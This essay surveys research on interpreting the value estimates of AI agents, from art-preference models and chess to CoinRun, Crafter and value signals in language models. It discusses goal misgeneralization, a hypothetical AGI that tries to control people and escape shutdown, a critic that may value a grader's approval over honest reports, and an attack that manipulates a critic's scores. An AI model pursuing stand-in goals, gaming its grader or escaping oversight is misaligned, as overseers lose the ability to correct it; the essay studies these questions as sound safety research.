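Psychologists study a simpler version of the same problem, called negative patterning. An animal gets food after a light and after a tone, but not when the two come together. If each cue has a value of 6, adding them gives 12 for the pair, but the correct value is 0. Rats can still learn to respond less to the pair than to either cue alone. The usual explanation is that they treat the combination as a third cue, which here would need a value of −12.

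A neural network can learn such combinations. Its early layers build new features out of the inputs, and in most critics the last layer adds up those features with learned weights, so most critics are linear in the features they build. Byrnes makes a more specific claim, that the critic's guess is roughly linear in the concepts of the world model. If he is right, an observer who understood those concepts could read the value of each one directly from the critic. If the critic builds its own combinations of concepts, the observer would have to understand those as well.

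### What predicts a person's taste in art

Studies of art offer some evidence about how well a simple sum can account for people's preferences. In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020) asked 1,359 people online to rate about 60 paintings each, and seven people in the laboratory to rate 1,001. They described every painting by 13 features. Nine could be measured by computer, such as contrast between hues, and four were human judgements, such as how concrete or abstract the painting was. For each person, their model multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results.

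The model predicted ratings of paintings left out of the fitting, and it did better than chance even with weights fitted to other people. The online raters fell into three groups: 78% apparently preferred scenery and impressionism, 15% preferred abstract art and fields of colour, and 7% preferred dynamic pictures such as cubist ones.

However, Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, report that features of this kind predict only about 20% of the variation in people's ratings. They suspected that much of the rest depends on whether a picture relates to the viewer's own life. To test this, they used a neural network to repaint photographs in the style of existing artworks, choosing photographs that matched the memories, interests and identities of 45 people. People liked the pictures made for them better than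 comparable pictures made for someone else, and about as much as real art. An observer who knew the exact weights of all 13 features could therefore still miss what mattered most to the viewer.

The features also overlapped. Iigaya and colleagues found that the computer-measured features predicted the human judgements fairly well, including judgements of how concrete a picture was. A large weight on concreteness might therefore partly reflect colours and shapes that tend to go with it, just as the value of the moon might come from the poster.

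In a later study, *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues scanned the brains of six people while each rated 1,000 paintings. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rose with how much a person liked a painting. Parietal and lateral prefrontal areas carried information about the painting's features, and their activity was linked to the medial area's while people looked at it. When the researchers also multiplied features in pairs, so that the effect of one could depend on another, their predictions of people's ratings improved only modestly. This fits the brain roughly adding up features, but the evidence is correlational, and the analysis would have missed combinations that involve personal memories.

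Other results are evidence against fixed weights. In laboratory data from *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences*, the hue measure had a positive effect on how much people liked fractal patterns but a negative effect on how much they liked snacks, while sharpness had a positive effect on both. So sharpness might have a single value, but hue apparently doesn't, unless "hue of a snack" counts as a separate concept.

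Iigaya and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the ratings without giving it any of their features. They could still read off features such as concreteness from its layers. However, features were readable even in the first 13 of its 16 layers, which had learned to recognise objects and were not retrained on people's ratings. Finding a concept inside a network therefore doesn't show that the score depends on it. To test that, researchers have to change the concept and see what happens to the score.

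### Four ways to measure a concept's share

Several methods exist for finding which concept in a thought is responsible for its high score, and researchers have already used one of them on the critic of a game-playing agent. All of them require someone to locate the concept in the world model first.

Ablation means switching a concept off and measuring how far the score falls. Gradient attribution measures how much the score would change if the concept became very slightly more or less active, and usually multiplies the result by the concept's activity. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To compute them here, one adds the concepts to an empty thought in every possible order and averages how much each concept changes the score when added. The fourth method swaps concepts between thoughts, for example by moving the moon from a poster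 to a mug.

The methods give the same answer if the critic just adds up values, but they can give very different answers if it doesn't. The table shows the moon's share of a moon poster's score of 6 under four critics. An empty thought scores 0, and both concepts are fully active.

| How the critic scores the poster | Ablation | Gradient | Shapley value | Moon moved to a thought with no other value |
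|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon adds 4, poster adds 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Either one is enough for 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Both are needed for 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the moon counts, and half attention is enough for 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Ablation misses the moon in the second row because the poster still gets the full score without it. To find such a backup, researchers would have to remove both concepts at once. Ablation also depends on the critic scoring what is left sensibly. If the agent has never thought of a poster with no picture, the critic's score for one may mean little. Researchers would have to remove the moon from the critic's input and not from the world model, because the world model might fill the gap with a different picture.

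Gradients take little compute because a single calculation covers every concept, but they are reliable only if the effect of a tiny change is a good guide to the effect of a large one. In the last row, the score has already reached its limit, so slightly reducing the moon's activity doesn't change it. Researchers can correct for this by adding up the gradients as the moon's activity rises from 0 to 1, which gives the right answer of 6.

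Shapley values always add up to the whole score, but the moon gets 3 whether either concept alone is enough or both are needed. They also depend on what counts as an empty thought and on the scores of many combinations that the agent might never think of. With 20 concepts there are more than a million combinations, so researchers usually score only a sample. The meaning of Shapley values also depends on the inputs. *Preserved Aesthetic Judgements in Parkinson's Disease* used them to analyse models that predicted how much people liked artworks, and the most important input was who was rating. This shows that tastes differed, but not what anyone liked.

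Swapping one concept for another is the most direct test of the linear model. If the moon has a fixed value, replacing it with the sun should change the score by the same amount on a poster, a mug and a trading card, as long as attention stays the same. If a moon poster scores 2 points more than a sun poster but a moon mug scores 3 points less than a sun mug, the critic isn't just adding up fixed values for each concept. The test is valid only if the world model represents the moon the same way in each thought, which researchers would have to check.

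All four methods let researchers separate concepts that always occur together in the agent's experience, by giving the critic an input the agent has never produced. This shows how the critic scores that input now, but the score may reflect an accident of learning, such as which concept came first, and it could change once the agent starts to encounter the concepts separately.

Researchers could also apply a method to the guess and the actual valence separately. Suppose the thought is of fighting an enemy, and they remove the enemy from the input to all the Thought Assessors. If the guess rises and the actual valence falls, the appeal of the fight came from the innate circuits, not from anything the critic had learned.

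## Is the valued concept a goal, a means or a stand-in?

If a critic gives a high value to the concept of a key, the agent may want keys for their own sake or only to open chests. The key may also stand in for something else that happened to be beside it throughout training. The score could be the same in each case, but the agent's behavior would differ among these cases once the chests were gone.

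### Means and ends in a critic

A critic gives value to useful steps as well as to what they lead to, which is why the charging robot's corridor had a value of 9. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and open a chest. Its only reward is 10 for opening the chest. With a discount factor of 0.9, being at the chest is worth 10, being at the open door 9 and holding the key 8.1. From these numbers alone, the agent seems to want the key almost as much as it wants to open the chest.

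To separate means from ends, an observer can subtract from each value whatever the next state accounts for:

V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Once a textbook critic has finished learning, its prediction errors average zero, so whatever remains after the subtraction must be the critic's expected reward for that step.

| State | Value | 0.9 × value of the next state | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the key | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
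| At the open door | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| At the chest | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Only the chest has any value left over, so only the chest is a goal. If the key scored 8.6 instead, 0.5 of its value would be unexplained. That could be because the programmers gave the agent a small reward for picking things up, or because the key also opens a second chest that the observer doesn't know about.

The calculation needs an accurate model of what follows each state. Suppose a guard takes the key away one time in five, leaving the agent with nothing. The critic would then learn a value of 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48 for the key. An observer whose model leaves out the guard would get 6.48 − 8.1 = −1.62, and might conclude that the agent dislikes holding keys.

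The critic's values also have to be consistent with each other. After its second run, the charging robot valued the doorway at 7.5 and the corridor at 2.25, so the subtraction gives 2.25 − 6.75 = −4.5 for the corridor, although nothing bad ever happened there. A stale value causes the opposite mistake. If someone empties the chest and only the chest's value has been updated, the door looks like a goal worth 9.

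If the critic trained with a discount factor of 0.95 but the observer assumes 0.9, about 0.5 is left over at both the door and the key. The same happens if every score, including the score for having finished, is 5 points too high. So 0.5 left over at the key alone is better evidence that the agent likes keys than 0.5 left over everywhere.

### Recovering reward from values

Researchers already use this subtraction to infer rewards from behaviour. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for imitating an expert, learns a value for each action and then calculates the reward for each step. The calculation requires the next state, which can come from the environment or a learned model. Hejna and Sadigh proved in *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) that, for a fixed policy, each set of action values matches exactly one reward function. This let them train agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours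 without a separate reward network. On simulated control and robotics tasks, their agents did about as well as ones trained by more complicated methods.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) sets the zero point before subtracting, by calibrating the values on a state that the agent never leaves, where the value should be zero. It also clips extreme results to keep training stable. These methods fit their values in order to recover rewards. An ordinary critic learns its values for a different purpose, so the amounts left after subtraction may be much noisier.

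Even so, a critic can reveal something that behaviour can't. A second agent might get 9 for going from the door to the chest and nothing for opening it. It would lose 10 for turning back from the chest and 1 for each step it waits there. Like the first agent, it would fetch the key, unlock the door and open the chest. But its critic would value being at the chest at 0, and the subtraction would give a reward of 9 at the door.

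The two agents' rewards differ by potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing the best course of action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that even unlimited data on behaviour can't distinguish rewards that differ in this way, but action values can. Action values still leave one ambiguity. If the chest holds gold half the time and silver the other half, the values are the same whether the agent gets 10 for either metal or 20 for gold and 0 for silver.

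Engineers would also have to record more than the advantages that many systems compute. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in the same state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that advantages alone do not determine potential shaping, so an observer with only advantages could not tell the two agents apart.

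A brain-like agent would need a different calculation, because Byrnes's critic predicts the next override rather than a discounted total. In his account, new value enters through the overrides, so an observer could log when they happen and what the agent is thinking about then. Byrnes used to argue that brain algorithms contain no deep distinction between means and ends, since a high-scoring thought is treated the same way whatever the reason for its score. He withdrew the argument in January 2026, deleting the passage and explaining that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant.

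### Agents that ran past the coin

The subtraction identifies the step on which reward arrives, but not which feature of that step the critic values. If every chest stood under a red lamp, a critic could credit all 10 points to the lamp and still pass the test. We wouldn't notice the mistake until the agent came across a lamp without a chest.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced mistakes of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, for which it receives a reward of 10. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random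 places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In another of their games, an agent collected keys and used them up opening chests, and it was rewarded only for the chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for another key was nearly always useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The agent had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests, but it kept pursuing them when they could no longer help it do that.

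The researchers examined the CoinRun agent's critic separately, using 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic gave much higher scores near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on the scores. Someone who compared those scores before releasing the agent would have learned that the agent didn't value the coin, without watching it fail to collect one.

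However, the critic did not fully predict what the agent would do. The researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's score was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actual agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic apparently assigned high value to being at the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

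This was possible because the critic in such a system trains the policy but doesn't choose the actions. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. In Byrnes's design, the critic's guess helps determine which thoughts are kept, so the agent's goal should differ less often from the one its critic has learned.

A better world model wouldn't necessarily correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased model of reward. Better predictions may make the agent less clumsy, but also more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. An AGI could understand coins and walls very well and still have a critic that assigns high value to the wall.

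### How training picks the stand-in

Training does little to teach an agent the difference between a goal and its stand-in if the two rarely separate. If the coin is away from the wall in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the wall misses at most about 0.1% of the coins. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved their agents' behaviour.

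For *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three maze games and varied how many levels separated the goal from the stand-in, from 0.001% to 10% of the total. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

The researchers also tried training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In practice, it usually worked with fewer separating levels than ordinary training needed. But in the keys-and-chests game, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible result badly. The method also did poorly when separating levels were very rare, unless it could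 create more by editing existing levels.

These results suggest checking the training record when interpreting a critic. If the critic scores "honest report" highly but training included almost no honest reports that displeased the grader, the critic may have learned to assign high value to the grader's approval.

It is hard to predict which feature of an object an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Most of the agents learned to pursue one object and then another. Brown and Young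 tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some colours and shapes that it had never seen.

Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and could then predict which object the agent would prefer in other pairs about 90% of the time. Features that an agent had learned to value in the first stage kept some of their value after the second, even when they were no longer part of the goal. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the new one gained less value, much as in blocking. A high score may therefore be left over from an earlier stage of training with a different goal.

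Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences from their training history with a model that added up the values of features. A version that included pairs of features did worse, although it was also simplified in another way. This fits the linear picture of value, but the objects had separable colours and shapes by design, and Brown and Young inferred the values from behaviour without examining any critics.

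Language models can move towards useless keys too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to move through small mazes to a goal square. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When there was a key on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those mazes, compared with 76% of matching mazes without a key.

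The instructions explained what keys and doors did, so the model may have taken the key as a hint, or it may have learned to associate keys with success in its earlier training. There was no critic to inspect, and the model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it wanted the key or misjudged what the key was for.

### What a label refers to

Even if the agent values the right thing, people may misidentify the concept. Byrnes's plan for mediocre alignment might use a video of someone saying "human flourishing" to find that concept in an AGI. But the neurons that activate might represent a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. An agent that valued either might produce endless recordings of the phrase.

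Byrnes accepts that this could happen. He suggests studying when else the neurons are active and what they connect to before changing any values. As with the coin and the wall, the most useful tests would be cases that separate the two possibilities. Researchers could show the AGI a silent film of people leading good lives, and then a politician promising human flourishing in a ruined city. If the neurons represent the right concept, they should respond more to the film.

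The label "deception" has another ambiguity, which Byrnes calls the first-person problem. Suppose the AGI watches a video in which Alice deceives Bob, and the programmers mark the scene as bad. The AGI may come to dislike deception by anyone, while the programmers want it to dislike its own deception of people. An AGI that objects to other people's lies might try to control those people, and Byrnes thinks its owners should shut it down before it escapes.

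Suppose a single lie by an AGI would prevent ten lies by others. If every lie counts as −1, an AGI that dislikes all deception equally gets −1 for lying and −10 for staying honest, so it lies. An AGI that dislikes only its own deception gets −1 for lying and 0 for staying honest, so it stays honest. An observer who knew only that the concept "deception" has a negative value couldn't predict whether the AGI would lie. Scoring "I deceive Bob" and "Alice deceives Bob" separately would help, if the observer could recognise how the AGI represents itself.

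The programmers could label the AGI's own actions instead of videos. Byrnes calls this scary, because the actions might be dangerous and the labels would again fail to separate lying from getting caught. He has no firm solution but hopes that research on human social instincts might help, since people readily form preferences about themselves from what they see others do. For example, someone whose friends all start wearing green lipstick may want to wear it too.

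Byrnes favours first-person preferences for early AGIs. He expects that an AGI that minded causing harm more than it minded harm in general would be cautious and would do nothing when in doubt. Some people might prefer an AGI that cared only about results, since concern for one's own part in events can lead to blame avoidance and fights over credit.

Human and AI concepts may not match at all. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called this the pointers problem in 2020. People value things as they appear in their own world models, and an AI with a different world model may have nothing that corresponds to those things. For example, someone might want her grandfather's ghost to be at peace. An AI that doesn't believe in ghosts could represent her belief, her grief and her grandfather, but none of these is what her wish is about.

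Anyone reading an AGI's critic faces the same difficulty. They might find that the AGI values a concept whose closest human equivalent is "fairness", and label it "fairness". The label might fit every case they checked and still be wrong in a case where the two concepts differ.

### Liking the moon

A correctly labelled concept with a high value is still not a goal. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes distinguishes concepts from plans and imagined futures. An agent can carry out a plan or try to bring about a future, but it can't carry out a concept such as the moon, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the moon by itself to be good. Byrnes draws on the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that people readily say they are for or against a country without having a particular policy in mind, such as where its border should run.

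The value an agent assigns to the moon is only a rule of thumb for scoring plans. It might lead one agent to build a telescope and another to train as an astronaut, depending on what else they value and which plans they think of. An imagined sandwich for dinner, by contrast, describes something to bring about, so it can serve as a goal, as the thought of eating cake did for Byrnes.

The rule of thumb also seems to give the wrong answer about blowing up the moon, since that thought certainly involves the moon. Byrnes suggested in 2023 that the thought has two steps, that the moon is present in the first and absent in the second, and that the critic responds to the change. If the moon's presence is worth 10 and its absence 0, the change is −10. He compared this to the difference between successive values in temporal-difference learning, but left out the details and was unsure of them.

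To find an agent's goals, an observer would therefore do better to look at how the agent scores whole futures than at how it scores single concepts. For example, in one future the moon survives but the agent never sees it again, and in another the moon is gone but the agent has a perfect simulation of it. An agent that scores the first higher probably cares about the moon itself, while one that scores the second higher may care only about seeing it. Byrnes treats such scores as snap judgements, which further thought can change.

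Low scores are harder to interpret. A person who hates the thought of some outcome may work to prevent it, perhaps by thinking instead about how good avoiding it would be. But negative valence also tends to push a thought out of mind, and Byrnes believes this is one reason people spend too little time considering how their plans might fail. An agent whose critic gives −9 to the moon's destruction might guard the moon carefully, or it might never think about the danger.

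## What have researchers found inside trained critics?

Researchers can't yet test this on a brain-like AGI, but they have examined the critics of several game-playing programs. Games are a convenient starting point because anyone who knows the rules can judge whether a critic's scores make sense.

### Piece values in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which serves as the critic and predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search procedure uses both outputs to choose each move, so the critic's scores affect what AlphaZero plays.

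Human beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. To find out whether the critic had learned similar values, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, took 100,000 positions from human games. They counted how many more pieces of each type the player to move had than the opponent, and looked for the weights that best predicted the critic's score v:

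v ≈ tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ + b)

Here d₁ to d₅ are the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, w₁ to w₅ are their weights, and b is a constant. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, as the value head does.

Because of the squeezing, the difference between two scores doesn't give a piece's weight. Suppose b is 0, a rook has a weight of 0.5 and a queen has a weight of 0.9. An extra rook then gives a score of 0.46, an extra queen 0.72, and both together 0.89. Subtracting scores would make the rook seem worth 0.46 on its own but only 0.17 alongside the extra queen, although its weight is the same in both positions.

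The piece weights changed as AlphaZero trained, and by about step 128,000 of a million they had settled near the values people use. This shows that the critic weights pieces in roughly the familiar ratios. But McGrath and colleagues did not report how much of the critic's score the piece counts left unexplained, so pieces may not account for most of it.

They also fitted the critic's scores to six broader concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. In the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, which covers three training runs, material (the strength of each side's pieces) and space had detectable weights after 2,000 training steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility took more than 8,000 steps to become detectable and became large only from about 32,000.

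Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, noticed a similar order in AlphaZero's play before he saw these results. He thought the version trained for 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material. That version lost all 100 games against the 32,000-step version. In his view, the 64,000-step version differed from the 32,000-step one mainly in how well it understood king safety.

McGrath and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations, so a concept might predict the critic's score only because it tends to occur with something else. Testing this by changing one concept at a time is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

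Human concepts may also not cover everything AlphaZero has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions as a test of whether people could understand and apply these concepts.

### Coins and buzzsaws in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents later ran past the coin. The agent's only reward came from collecting the coin at the end of a level, so its critic estimated the chance of completing the level, with a small discount for delay.

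Researchers attributed the critic's estimate to features in one of the network's hidden layers. To label each feature, they looked at the parts of the screen that activated it most strongly. They could then watch a game and see which objects were raising or lowering the estimate.

Twice, the critic reacted to an object that wasn't there. Its estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step when a yellow-brown background shape appeared next to a wall, and Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, apparently because the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

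The first explanation is less certain than the second. A feature that people label "coin" might partly respond to the wall beside the coin, since Langosco and colleagues' critic gave the wall a high value and did not respond to the coin.

The agent failed about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues examined some of these failures and could usually explain them afterwards. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted into the saw. Explaining a failure afterwards is easier than predicting one, but the researchers also ran a more demanding test, in which they edited the network's weights to blind the agent to a chosen feature and then counted what it ran into over 10,000 levels.

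| Agent | Failed because of a buzzsaw | Failed because of an enemy moving left | Failed because of an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often without measurably affecting its other abilities, so the label was largely right. But the edited agent still did much better than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had another way of detecting them, which an observer monitoring only the labelled feature would have missed.

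The edits also don't show that the critic's estimate controlled the agent. Hilton and colleagues edited a layer that the policy and the critic shared, so each edit affected the input to both.

### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in agents trained on many different levels. They varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently rated how readable the features were. The table gives the average ratings.

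| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise them. The critic of one such agent seemed to have learned how many steps remained in each level, and it relied on irrelevant background objects. With 100,000 levels, memorising is impractical, so the network has to recognise buzzsaws and enemies wherever they appear.

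The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call their explanation "highly unproven". But if it is right, an AGI with varied experience might have a critic whose scores depend on things people recognise.

### Why a pickaxe can lower the score

More recently, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a critic by editing its inputs in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it achieves each of 22 goals, such as collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health rises or falls.

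Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. If the critic had learned only that diamonds go with reward, it would give a higher score whenever a diamond was visible, even if the agent had no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond and made versions of each with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. The critic scored the version with both highest in 95.6% of cases. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%.

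The critic's score also depended on the agent's needs. In 82% of cases, water in view raised the score most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

But inventories from late in the game, surprisingly, usually lowered the score. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories from an early and a late moment in each of 10,000 games, and in 89% of games the late inventory lowered the score at both moments. The agent had no memory, so its inventory was a useful clue to which one-off rewards it had already collected.

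The critic typically scored a scene with stone lower if the agent had a wooden pickaxe, even though collecting stone requires one. It was treating the pickaxe as a sign that some rewards were no longer available. Someone reading the scores might wrongly conclude that the agent disliked pickaxes.

The agent also often walked into lava, which ended 69% of its games. Lava kills the agent without the penalty for losing health. Once few other rewards remain, staying alive can bring more penalties than rewards. For example, with the agent's discount factor of 0.99, losing a health point now and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it did not behave this way.

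The critic's score was negative just before 72% of the deaths in lava, which might have warned an observer. But slightly negative scores may also have been common when the agent kept going, because the score could stay near zero for much of a game. As in CoinRun, the critic didn't choose the agent's actions.

Agents in the Dreamer family are closer to Byrnes's design, because they learn a world model and use a critic to score imagined outcomes. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of robustness tests for such agents, includes an attack that alters the agent's observations to lower the critic's score, on the reasoning that an agent that undervalues promising situations may avoid useful actions. Most attempts to interpret these systems focus on the world model, not the critic. The tests reviewed in *RolloutFaith* (2026), for example, include checking whether a model's internal activity encodes the state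 of an Atari game. None of the reviewed tests changes an internal representation once and follows the effect on the model's later predictions.

### Language models without critics

These findings are harder to apply to language models, because developers normally release them without a critic and often train them without one. One common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse answers instead of a critic. Another compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely.

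A language model might still represent how well it is doing, since that would help it decide whether to continue a line of reasoning. Researchers look for such signals with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. But a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information.

Suppose a model chooses between tasks using a score of 2a, where a is the activity of one feature. The activity of a second feature, b, always equals a in the researchers' data but does not affect the choice. Steering means adding activity along a chosen direction and observing what happens.

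| Direction the probe finds | Accuracy in predicting choices | Change in the model's score after steering by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Perfect | 2 |
| b | Perfect | 0 |
| Halfway between a and b | Perfect | 1.4 |

Steering can distinguish these directions, but the probe's accuracy can't. In the last row, steering works only because the direction includes some of *a*, so successful steering doesn't prove that researchers have found exactly what the model uses.

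In real networks too, a probe can read information that has little effect on the output. AlphaZero's early layers contain information about imbalance, a term in Stockfish's evaluation that includes things like the advantage of having two bishops. But this information can't be read in the same way from the last shared layer, and imbalance has almost no weight in predicting the critic's score.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that received conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases raised the measure of steering success only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with a direction that separated them less well raised the measure to 0.530.

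Steering can also mislead in the other direction, because a large enough push may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, and the resulting behaviour may have little to do with how it normally decides. The evidence is better when a small change shifts behaviour as expected and changes of the same size in random directions do nothing. Researchers can also copy activity from one real case into another and see whether the network's choice changes to match the first case.

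### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used temporal-difference learning to train a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well with fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons as with all of them. The researchers call the neurons in this small subset value neurons.

The researchers then switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left average accuracy at 74.6%. Switching off the value neurons had little effect on two tests of factual recall, so it didn't disable the whole model.

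This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses them to estimate its chances of success. Removing them would have the same effect if they also carried information the model needs for arithmetic. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that some of the neurons may simply have unusually large activity.

The predictions were also only modestly accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, value neurons scored an average of 0.67 at predicting success before the model began its answer. Predictions based only on the length of the question scored 0.62, and for the smallest model they were more accurate than the neurons' predictions.

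Xu and colleagues also looked for a counterpart to dopamine's prediction error. They estimated how each paragraph of an answer changed the model's chance of success by having the model finish the answer many times from the end of that paragraph. They then trained a second probe to predict large changes from the model's internal activity. When they used this probe to choose each next step from four candidates, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice. The researchers could use the signal to improve accuracy, but the models might not have been using it themselves.

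### A signal for staying on course

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) tested more directly whether a value-like signal affects what a language model does. They used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They recorded the activity of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, as it processed paragraphs in which the player had worked out the rule. They took the model's average activity after the point where the text satisfied the rule, subtracted its average activity before that point, and called the resulting direction the value axis.

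The axis also worked outside the game. On competition maths problems, activity along it was higher when the model expressed confidence in its answer, and dropped just before the model changed course with a word like "Wait". The model backtracked less when Jiang and colleagues steered it towards high value, and more when they steered it towards low value.

They also asked the model whether an unfinished solution was likely to be correct. Steering towards high value made it answer "yes" more often. When they asked whether the solution was likely to be incorrect, the same steering made it answer "yes" less often, so the steering wasn't just making "yes" more likely.

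This resembles valence in Byrnes's account in one respect, but the value axis doesn't seem to show which option the model prefers. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 versions of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest value in 36% of trials, up from 21%, but only when it appeared in the model's own answer. Raising the value of a word in the user's list did not make the model pick it more often.

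The axis is therefore better evidence of how confident the model is than of what it wants. Some of Qwen3-8B's lowest values were for questions about whether Taiwan is part of China. An observer who read those values as desires might conclude that the model disliked Taiwan, when it may only have been unsure of giving a good answer.

### A signal that changes choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered two language models pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose to do. They used these choices to calculate a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activity as it read a single task.

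For Gemma-3-27B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics that the researchers had left out of training. To check that the probe wasn't just recognising what a task was about, they trained a second probe on the output of a separate network that represents the meaning of text. The second probe predicted the choices less well.

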